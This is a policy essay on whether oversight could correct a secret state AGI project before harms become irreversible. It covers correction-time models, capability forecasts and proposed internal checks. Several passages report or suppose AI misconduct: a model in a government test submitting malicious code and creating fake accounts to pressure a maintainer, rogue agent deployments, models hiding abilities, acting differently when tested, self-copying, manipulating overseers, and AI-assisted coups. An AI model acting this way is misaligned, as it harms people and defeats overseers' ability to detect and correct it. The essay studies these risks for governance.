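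The families have no official explanation of why their relatives died. They have little chance of getting one from an American court, because the Tort Claims Act excludes claims over combat and injuries in foreign countries. Congress could demand the findings. The leaks to reporters suggest that some officials want the cause known, but without the Pentagon's evidence, outsiders can't judge how much the AI was to blame. Private companies built the software, but that didn't make its use easier to investigate.

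Secrecy may soon cover more civilian research too. In early December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The agency wanted any further work to go through a small team that coordinated with it, according to a summary on Digg. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

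The agency has two conflicting reasons to keep such weaknesses quiet. It protects American government networks and may want time to repair them, but it also breaks into foreign networks and may want to use the weaknesses itself. The public cannot tell which reason mattered more. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other countries will probably make the same discoveries.

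OpenAI and Anthropic answered the request on December 5 with a joint statement that did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. As private companies, they could discuss the matter in public and keep working. The director of a national laboratory would probably have received the request as an order, which might well have been classified.

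### A state institute that investigated its own test

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was more open about a failure of its own. During one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. It says no harm resulted.

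The institute had disclosed the failure by August 24, as LawAI (2026) noted when it held an event on such incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed serious failures of their own around the same time. In October, the institute published a longer inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Institute staff had replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

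The public had a detailed explanation about three months after the incident. In the nine older cases, even the main disclosure took a median of 22 years. The comparison makes the institute look somewhat better than it should, because it was not running a weapons program and the model had acted on the open internet, where outsiders could notice the code and the fake accounts. The institute also investigated itself, so readers have to trust its choice of what to include.

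It still shows that a state body can work with one of the most powerful AI models and publish an embarrassing mistake within months. The institute is part of Britain's science ministry rather than its defense ministry, and it has a stated purpose of informing people about AI risks. An American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Fable's safeguards in June. The public learned of the favorable result from Anthropic, which wanted to put the model back on sale.

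## Whether delayed correction is fast enough for AI risks

The 2015 law that ended the bulk collection of phone records came almost 14 years late, but it still helped everyone whose records the NSA would otherwise have gone on collecting. A law passed after an AI system had escaped human control might help nobody. This difference is the basis of an argument against relying on Congress, the courts and the press to catch up with a secret AGI project:

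1. Outside checks usually take years to correct a secret program.
2. They would take about as long to correct a secret AGI project.
3. Some harms from such a project could become irreversible within months.
4. No later law, judgment or election can undo an irreversible harm.
5. So for those harms, correction would come too late.

Premise 4 is true by definition. The record supports premise 1, since correction took a median of 13 years in the nine known cases, though the range was 3 to 30 years. The other two premises are about the future, and people who study AI disagree sharply about them.

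### Which harms can be undone late

Many harms from a secret AGI project would resemble those of ordinary government programs. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, the government was late to correct automated decisions. From 2015 the welfare agency used a crude calculation to estimate people's past incomes and told them to repay benefits. In November 2019 a court declared one of these debts unlawful. The government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and it refunded what it had collected. But a royal commission later heard from the mothers of two men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

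| Harm | What a late correction can do | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted money | End the spending | Most of the money |
| Unlawful surveillance | Stop the collection and delete the official copies | The privacy people have already lost |
| Biased or mistaken decisions | Reverse them and pay compensation | Years without a job, a benefit or freedom |
| Theft of an AI model | Improve security and prepare defenses | Control over the stolen copy |
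| Loss of control over an AI system | Shut the system down, if people still can | Human control, if they can't |
| Seizure of power with AI's help | Remove the people who seized it, if anyone still can | Democratic government, if nobody can |

In the first three rows, delay increases the damage, but correction still helps however late it comes. In the last two, correction may no longer help at all after some point.

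In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. The report adds that this could happen before a project releases anything. During training or internal use, a system might copy itself to outside computers, manipulate its overseers, or speed up research until people could no longer follow it. In that case, an outsider who waited to inspect a public product would be too late.

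Smaller losses of control are reversible. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British government test in July 2026, but it caused no lasting harm, according to the institute that ran the test. Earlier that year, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. People could probably find and stop such a small group of today's agents, but they might not be able to stop much more capable ones.

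People have also reversed seizures of power. Argentine officers seized power in 1976 and killed thousands of people. Their government fell in 1983 after losing a war, and a civilian court convicted its leaders two years later. The officers had depended on soldiers, civil servants and taxpayers, who could stop cooperating. A ruler who could replace these people with AI systems might be much harder to remove.

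### The three parts of correction time

An outside check has to do three things before it can end a harmful secret practice. Somebody outside has to discover the practice (taking time *D*), someone has to establish the facts well enough to justify a decision (*F*), and a body with authority has to act (*A*). The correction time is then

*C* = *D* + *F* + *A*

Correction comes soon enough only when *C* is less than *T*, the time from the start of the practice until the harm becomes irreversible.

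The next table gives three possible values for each part, all taken from American or British cases or from Grimes's formula for leaks.

| | Discovery | Facts | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic** | 2 months | ½ month | ½ month | **3 months** |
| **Middling** | 12 months | 7 months | 17 months | **36 months** |
| **Pessimistic** | 120 months | 69 months | 11 months | **200 months** |

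The optimistic row combines the fastest times from three cases. In 2019 a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president reached Congress two months after the call. William Penney finished his inquiry into the Windscale fire in about two weeks, and Anthropic got its first court order against the Pentagon 17 days after suing.

In the middling row, the time to discovery is how long a secret known to 5,000 people would take to reach a 50% chance of leaking, according to Grimes's formula with the higher of his leak rates. The other two figures come from the phone records case, when the privacy board reported seven months after Edward Snowden's leak and Congress acted 17 months after the report.

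The pessimistic row assumes that AI has replaced most of the staff, so only 300 people know the secret and the chance of a leak takes ten years to reach 50%. It also assumes that the Senate committee takes as long as it did over CIA interrogation, from March 2009 to December 2014, and that Congress then takes as long as it did to write limits on interrogation into law. The total delay could be even longer, because Grimes's lower leak rate would make discovery far slower.

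Adding up the parts of the delay can overstate its total length because they sometimes overlap. A judge can suspend a practice before anyone has all the facts, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case in March 2026. President Obama banned the CIA's harsh interrogation methods almost six years before the Senate published its findings.

Fast progress could also make *F* longer, since investigators may finish a report about a system that the project has already replaced. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that about six weeks later, METR put the factor at roughly two. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A committee that took seven months to write its report would have had to revise it several times.

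### How fast the models are improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than fifty tests into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. The best score has risen from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 now, according to Globaia. If it keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will gain 42 points during a three-year correction, about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-4 and the best current model.

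The index mostly reflects tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI also looked for a 2024 acceleration in other measures, and one of the four it tried stayed on its old trend. That measure is a coding test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies may have concentrated their training on other kinds of task.

A second measure, pretraining loss, applies to an earlier stage of a model's development, when it learns to predict text. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses among when it guesses what comes next. A better model has a lower loss. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in November 2026, hoping developers would use them for shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

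In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and has fallen by about 14 percent a year since. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

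This might not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once. If this explanation is right, the loss should start falling more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Nobody can tell yet, because there is less than a year of data since the change.

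Loss also doesn't measure a large part of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic's chief science officer also names this as a weakness of using loss to set safety limits (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

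In 2026 the prediction loss of OpenAI's models broke from its earlier trend, while Epoch's capabilities index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested a possible explanation, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. This is only a hypothesis, according to the article.

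The measure closest to self-improving AI is how well models do research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight unpublished problems in AI research. Each model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems with the same AI system, and the study compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

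Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it could typically match in about 17 hours of computing what took them 40. This estimate is based on only eight problems, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Both trends can be real, because progress on a research problem usually slows toward the end. A model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's best result many hours earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, clear results, and such problems probably suit AI better than most research does.

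A small METR trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), found a similar gain in speed. METR asked people to make a piece of AI training software run faster and randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which was released four months after Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The trial tested only one task, and METR describes it as a pilot.

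### Forecasts of automated research

Many forecasters expect progress to speed up sharply if AI takes over AI research, because each improvement would help produce the next. Some evidence suggests this has begun. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

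Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would mean for the company's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
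2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power, progress that is *s* times as fast then requires *s*² times as much work.
3. That makes four to nine times as much work, and perhaps ten times as much now, because the easiest discoveries come first.

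Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI had made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's result. If the acceleration keeps compounding, the simplest extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year.

The second step is a guess that affects the answer a lot. If researchers' work mattered twice as much as experiments, the same reasoning would give a speedup of about three to five times in that step. The published data also fit another explanation. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have made the jump to reasoning models a year after OpenAI. Each company's progress has roughly doubled in speed only once. METR saw other evidence that AI was responsible, but Anthropic did not let METR publish it.

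Several tests suggest slower change:

- Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early results from a test of innovation.
- Epoch AI tried the two models with the highest capability scores on real tasks from its own office. Neither met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.
- When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff did not find a single one useful, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

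A simple model by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, forecast that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Kwa published it in February 2026, before the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss. The futurist Ramez Naam also doubts that self-improvement will suddenly take off (Naam, 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*).

The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is in between. Its median date for superintelligence was mid-2030, but it moved to late 2028 when Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the model's estimate of research skill with their own results. They call this substitution naive because it assumes the three-month doubling continues and applies to research inside the leading companies.

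### A worked example

Suppose in January 2027 a secret state project tests whether its staff can control their newest model, and the model fails. Managers hide the result and use the model to design its successors. The harm becomes irreversible once one of those successors can keep running after officials try to switch it off.

Nobody knows how long that would take, so the next table uses a rough stand-in, the time until each forecast's date for superintelligence or, in Kwa's case, for nearly complete automation of AI research. It shows how many months early (+) or late (−) each correction would be.

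| Correction time | Kwa, 2032 (60 months) | AI Futures Model, mid-2030 (42 months) | Same model with TasteVal, late 2028 (23 months) | Cotra's naive extrapolation, November 2027 (10 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic: 3 months** | +57 | +39 | +20 | +7 |
| **Middling: 36 months** | +24 | +6 | −13 | −26 |
| **Pessimistic: 200 months** | −140 | −158 | −177 | −190 |

Under every forecast, the optimistic correction comes in time and the pessimistic one comes too late. The disagreement about AI's speed therefore matters most if correction takes about three years. Of the nine past cases, only the plutonium injections ended that quickly, and officials ended those themselves.

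Quicker leaks would not be enough. Even if a whistleblower in the middling case told the public about the failed test on the first day, establishing the facts and reaching a decision would still take 24 months, a month too long for the late-2028 forecast. Congress or a court would also have to act faster than Congress did over the phone records.

The starting date also matters. If the managers hid their failed test in January 2028 instead, there would be 30 months to correct the problem before the mid-2030 forecast date, and the middling correction would come six months too late.

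These comparisons assume that correction comes too late once superintelligence arrives, which could be wrong in either direction. Superintelligence might stay under control even in a badly run project, in which case correction would be worthwhile at any date. A weaker system could also copy itself onto outside computers without permission, sooner than any of the forecasts imply. Premise 3 is therefore a serious possibility but far from certain. Premise 2 depends on how much a government and its critics would differ from those of the past.

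### When a project weakens its correctors

The analysis so far treats *C* as a fixed number that the project does not affect. Officials in past programs did try to affect it. Richard Helms destroyed the CIA's files on its drug experiments, and CIA officers searched the computers of Senate staff who were investigating interrogation. An AGI project would have much more powerful tools for this.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed help from many others, any of whom might refuse, but that advanced AI could do much of that work instead.

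Refusal by officials has mattered in the past. On June 23, 1972, President Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to tell the FBI to limit its investigation of the Watergate break-in. The CIA's deputy director, Vernon Walters, passed on the message, but when the FBI's acting director asked for it in writing about two weeks later, Walters declined, and the investigation went on. An AI system trained to obey the president might have put the request in writing.

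A project could also weaken outside checks without a coup. It might use AI to identify reporters' sources, influence voters or find material for blackmailing a senator. Each of these would slow correction, which would give the project more time to do the same again.

A simple formula shows how this could get out of hand. Suppose that correction would normally take *C*₀ months, but that the project adds *k* months of delay for every month it continues. The total then becomes

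*C* = *C*₀ / (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.5, the middling correction takes 72 months rather than 36, and the optimistic one takes six months rather than three. If *k* is 0.9, the middling correction takes 30 years. If *k* reaches 1, correction never happens, because the project adds delay as fast as its critics make progress.

Real institutions don't behave this neatly, and interference can backfire, as when the destruction of the CIA's interrogation tapes prompted the Senate's inquiry. But the formula shows why speed matters more when a project can interfere with its own correction. The same interference adds three months to a quick correction and three years to one of medium speed.

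This possibility also makes it harder to separate harms that can wait for correction from harms that can't. Unlawful surveillance can normally be corrected later, but that may not be true if the project is watching the judges and reporters who would correct it.

### Governments can act quickly when alarmed

Premise 2 assumes that a secret AGI project would meet the same slow response as earlier programs. But people might take an AI emergency much more seriously than they took the copying of telegrams. Governments have moved fast when they saw a danger to life. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of a crash in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, and cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its release in June 2026.

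Officials can send warnings even faster. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time for these messages from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, who suggests a similar channel for a centralized AGI project.

These examples weaken the argument, but less than they seem to. The Ethiopian Airlines crash was the second of a Boeing 737 MAX in under five months, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators had let the planes keep flying after the first. They acted quickly once two visible accidents had supplied most of the evidence. An irreversible AI accident might happen only once, so regulators may not be able to wait for a pattern.

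In both of the regulators' cases, officials also acted against a private company's product, whereas the leaders of a secret state project would have to halt their own. CRITIC would get the news to the president within the hour, but that might change nothing if the president had ordered the risky work. A fast executive speeds up correction only if it isn't the source of the problem, or if the warning also reaches someone outside the executive.

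Fast correction also has drawbacks. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that when Fable 5 came back after 18 days, its stricter safety filters could also block legitimate work such as fixing bugs. That is a small harm if the danger was real, but a government that shut down projects on weak evidence would soon face pressure to stop.

### Whether AI can speed up investigations

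AI might help investigators establish the facts faster. The Church Committee's staff had to read through hundreds of pages about CIA misdeeds to find one reference to the copying of telegrams. An AI system could search millions of pages of a project's records for similar references within hours.

Researchers already use AI this way on a small scale. For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor read the complete record of every research run and look for cheating. The auditor found none in the final results of several leading models. The researchers themselves checked every case it flagged, which would catch false accusations but not cheating the auditor missed.

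The auditor was a version of Opus 5.5, one of the models being tested. This was probably harmless in research, but in a secret project, an auditor built from the project's own model could share that model's faults or, in the worst case, its hidden loyalties.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. METR researchers used AI agents to explore 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of ability. METR reported that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. AI helped reveal this problem, but a model under investigation that had the same skill would make the results less reliable.

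AI can shorten *F* only for someone who has the records. It would not have helped Congressman Engel, who could not find out what the Manhattan Project was for, and it would have helped the widows in *Reynolds* very little. In the middling example, even an instant investigation would save only seven months, and if the late-2028 forecast is right, the correction would still come six months too late.

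### Whether private companies would do better

Supporters of nationalization can reply that companies are secretive too. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access to its internal data, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect information that could help its competitors.

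Companies can also be slow to answer for what they hide. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States for about seven years with software that cheated on emissions tests. University researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road and published results that raised suspicion in May 2014, and regulators accused the company 16 months later. Seven years is shorter than the delay in most of the nine government cases, but much too long for an AI system under any of the four forecasts.

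The Volkswagen researchers could test a car that anyone could buy. Outsiders can also test a public AI model, but a company's unreleased models are almost as hard to examine as a government's. If the danger first appears in those models, outsiders would not discover it much sooner under private ownership.

Openness may save more time after a mistake has been made. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and to say whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. This gave critics enough to act on, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full report. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published their loss figures, though no law required them to. In a classified project, an employee who revealed that progress had doubled could go to prison, and Congress would have to fight the executive branch for the documents.

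A private company therefore probably gets corrected sooner than a secret state project, but perhaps not soon enough. That is still a good argument against treating private development as safe, but a weaker one for nationalization, because a government that takes over a secretive company inherits its secrets and gains the power to classify them.

### Whether a state project would race less

The remaining reply is about *T* rather than *C*. Companies in a race have a reason to skip safety work, and a single state project would have no American rival to beat. If it moved more slowly, the press and Congress would have more time to catch up.

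Forethought finds this argument less convincing than it sounds, because teams inside one project can still race each other. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's products and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

Competition with China matters more. A state project that combined all the American companies' computing power might gain a longer lead over China, which it could use to pause just before its systems became dangerous. That would be an advantage, as long as China did not respond by speeding up. But a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause then, even with a comfortable lead.

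In the worked example, the middling correction would come in time only if the project delayed the dangerous stage by more than 13 months on the late-2028 forecast, or more than two years on Cotra's extrapolation. Project leaders could choose to wait that long, but they would have to decide before outsiders knew of any reason to wait.

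## Checks that could stop a secret AI project before harm is done

A check that has to work within months must rely on people already inside the project or on information that reaches outsiders on a fixed schedule, because a leak could come too late. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and developed internal checks for a government AGI project, without taking a position on whether the government should start one.

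### Checks inside the project

The table lists her main proposals. She says little about who could abolish the checks, so the last column is based on how American agencies work now.

| Check | Who learns of the danger | Who can order a halt | How fast | Who could remove the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required reports | The Board, chosen executive officials, the audit and risk teams | Nobody, by the report alone | Every quarter, or at once for a listed danger | The Board, which sets the reporting rules |
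| Emergency pause | A duty officer, then the audit and risk teams, then the Board | Any technical employee, or the president | At once | Project leaders, unless a law protects it |
| Checkpoints | The Board | The Board, by withholding approval | Before each new stage | Congress by law, or the president by firing members |
| Audit and risk teams | The teams, then the Board | Nobody | At each checkpoint | Project leaders or the president |
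| Dissent channel | A review panel | Nobody directly | Probably weeks or months | Project leaders, unless a law protects it |

Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI's own rules called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, OpenAI's rule would lead to three reports and each of the others to one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants teams to report an ability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require a halt.

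The pause rule gives the most power to junior staff. An engineer who thought a model was trying to break out of its training environment could stop the training run immediately by telling a duty officer, who would have no authority to refuse. The engineer would justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If they found the concern credible, it would go to the Board and a senior executive official within several more hours, and the Board would decide whether to resume training. The duty officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same officer, because the data center would have no outside connection.

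Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power, with a cord that stops the production line. A spy or a nervous employee could keep halting the project, but each short halt would take little time. If each of 300 employees raised a false alarm once in ten years, the project would stop 30 times a year. At an hour each, these halts would take up about 0.3 percent of the project's time. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people.

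The project would have to stop at several points unless a supermajority of the Board voted to accept the technical team's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. She suggests holding these votes before and after the first stage of training, before staff start using the model, and before it gets access to new systems or data.

The Board would also have to decide what "safe enough" means. American nuclear regulators expect a reactor design to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. That is about 1 percent a year, a hundred times the reactor limit, for a far worse accident. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that following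 her rules would probably delay AGI and that the project should accept the delay, though a government racing China might well refuse.

The Board would consist of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. It would judge only whether a step was technically safe, leaving diplomacy and military strategy to others. An audit team would check whether staff followed the rules and whether the rules worked. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse separates the risk team from the managers because people who want a project to continue may underestimate its dangers, even unintentionally.

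Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could use a dissent channel modeled on the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses civilian reactors. A panel of three experts from outside the employee's chain of command would hear the case. The employee could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal. Whistleblower law would also need to change. It protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but the danger from a new AI model may be hard to specify.

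The *Challenger* space shuttle disaster of January 1986 suggests that dissent is much more useful when the people who object can also halt the work. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. Seven astronauts died the next morning. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rule, one of those engineers could have stopped the countdown.

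### Warnings that reach only leaders

Her precedent for urgent warnings is CRITIC, the alert system that cut delivery times to the White House from an average of nine and a half hours to less than an hour. The CIA's *Notes on Critic System* describes a 1957 study of reports on a crisis between Turkey and Syria and on Soviet military activity, which found that many important messages took more than 24 hours. In August 1958, according to the NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President*, President Eisenhower approved a target of delivery within ten minutes of someone recognizing the news as critical, which no communications system could meet at the time.

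CRITIC became so much faster because its messages override all other traffic and go to every recipient at once. In the 1979 version Hastings-Woodhouse describes, any government official could write an alert, but only the NSA could transmit it. An AGI project would have to let contractors write alerts too. She also recommends copying the State Department's drills, in which staff practice delivering an alert in under ten minutes.

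All of the recipients work for the government, mostly in the executive branch. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2015), a 2015 directive defines critical information as information about threats that need the immediate attention of the president and the National Security Council. Its examples concern foreign governments, organizations and individuals. An American model that escaped from an American laboratory might fit the general definition, but officials would be wise to decide whether it does before one escapes.

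A fast alert would still be useless if the president had already accepted the risk. Congress could partly fix this by requiring the system to send the same alert to a few legislators, who could at least object before the project went further.

### A danger that Oak Ridge workers could not recognize

Fast alerts also depend on somebody recognizing the danger, which secrecy prevented at wartime Oak Ridge. The plant separated uranium 235 for the atomic bomb, and most of its workers did not know what the material was. If too much of it collected in one place, an accidental chain reaction could give everyone nearby a deadly dose of radiation.

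The physicist Emilio Segrè came from Los Alamos to check on the work and saw people moving large containers of uranium dissolved in water. Army officers at the plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought they were staying well below it. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which lets a chain reaction start with much less uranium.

Richard Feynman, one of the physicists who then worked out safe limits, told the story in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain the danger, although Army rules kept such information from the plant. If the officers objected, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the hazard worked. A colonel asked for five minutes, then agreed. Feynman explained neutrons to the engineers, who redesigned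 parts of the plant.

Feynman was a famous storyteller recalling events from thirty years before, so he may have embellished some details. But the case is good evidence that people inside a secret program can correct it, and much faster than the 13 years that outsiders and officials typically took in the nine known cases. The correction depended on Segrè being allowed into a plant where he did not work and knowing physics that its staff did not. An AI project could have the same gap in knowledge between teams. Engineers training a model might not know that colleagues in another compartment had caught an earlier version hiding its abilities, and a list of reporting triggers would not help them if they did not know what to look for. Hastings-Woodhouse's auditors could catch such problems, as Segrè did, if their clearances covered every compartment.

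The colonel had an easier decision than the head of an AGI project might have. An accident at Oak Ridge would have delayed the bomb, so preventing one also protected the schedule. If an auditor said a model needed another year of safety work, the head of the AGI project might have to give up a lead over China to follow the advice.

### The argument against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks that the people inside a secret project would be too few to get these decisions right. He makes the argument in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in 2025:

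1. Companies already have a new capability for roughly three to nine months before they announce it. The leaders of an AGI project would want to wait longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a forced shutdown.
2. They could wait longer, because AI would do much of the research and few people would need to know.
3. A few dozen people would therefore have to work out whether the systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.
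4. Some faults make an AI system try to stop people from noticing and fixing them. In a hurried project, a few such faults are likely, and one could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its makers.
5. Even if the systems worked as intended, a tiny group would control them and would be tempted to abuse that power. Members who had taken reckless decisions might also cling to power to avoid a trial.

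Kokotajlo expects the project's leaders to tell the president early, even if their intentions are bad. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already approved it would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. This is another reason to doubt that alerting the White House would be enough.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which is a prediction about systems that nobody has built. More reviewers would help only if they could find faults that the insiders had missed. That is plausible, since the insiders would be few, tired and eager for the project to succeed, but even ten thousand outsiders could miss a fault that the system was good at hiding.

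Kokotajlo used to accept the main argument for secrecy, that announcing progress makes rivals race harder and cut corners. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out about the progress through spying, as Stalin did about the atomic bomb. This reply is weaker for terrorists, criminals and small companies, which have no large spy services. He concedes that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner, and says he isn't confident in his conclusions.

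His compromise is to tell the public what the systems can do and let outside scientists study them, but to keep the weights secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a working model. Once a system passed agreed test scores, the project would publish the results of its best internal models. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the project uses internally, compared with a few dozen insiders. The project would also publish its safety case, and employees could criticize it publicly without asking permission.

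The US government tried partial disclosure in August 1945, days after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It published a report by the physicist Henry Smyth that explained the general science of the bomb but left out most of the engineering. Citizens could then debate atomic energy with some idea of what it was. Soviet scientists read the report too. They noticed that a later version dropped a sentence about an unexpected problem in the plutonium reactors, and concluded that the problem mattered.

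For an AGI project, the line could run roughly as follows. The table extends Kokotajlo's compromise to some items he doesn't discuss.

| Information | Publish? | What an enemy could gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Yes | Knowledge that the ability is possible |
| The safety case | Yes, without details of successful attacks | Some idea of the defenses |
| Each emergency pause and its length | Yes | Very little |
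| Model weights | No | A working copy of the model |
| Training methods | No | A shortcut to building a similar model |
| Working cyberattacks or weapon instructions | No | The means to do harm at once |

Researcher access is the hardest part to defend on security grounds. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers, and with 10,000 users, some would probably try. The project could limit how many questions each researcher asked and give only a smaller group access to the most dangerous abilities. Because the project could publish false or incomplete results, someone independent would have to check them before release.

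Publication would mainly shorten the time outsiders need to discover a problem. With quarterly reports, discovery would take at most three months instead of the 12 in the middling example. The other 24 months in that example would remain unless somebody had the power to order a pause first.

### Outsiders inside the secret

Some outsiders could have clearances, votes or deadlines that let them act while the project stayed secret.

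| Device | What outsiders learn | Power to halt | Likely speed | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared opposing counsel | The classified argument for a training run | None, but a judge or the Board could halt it | Days or weeks | The executive, by withdrawing a clearance |
| Independent evaluators | How the model behaves in tests | None | Weeks | Whoever controls access to the model |
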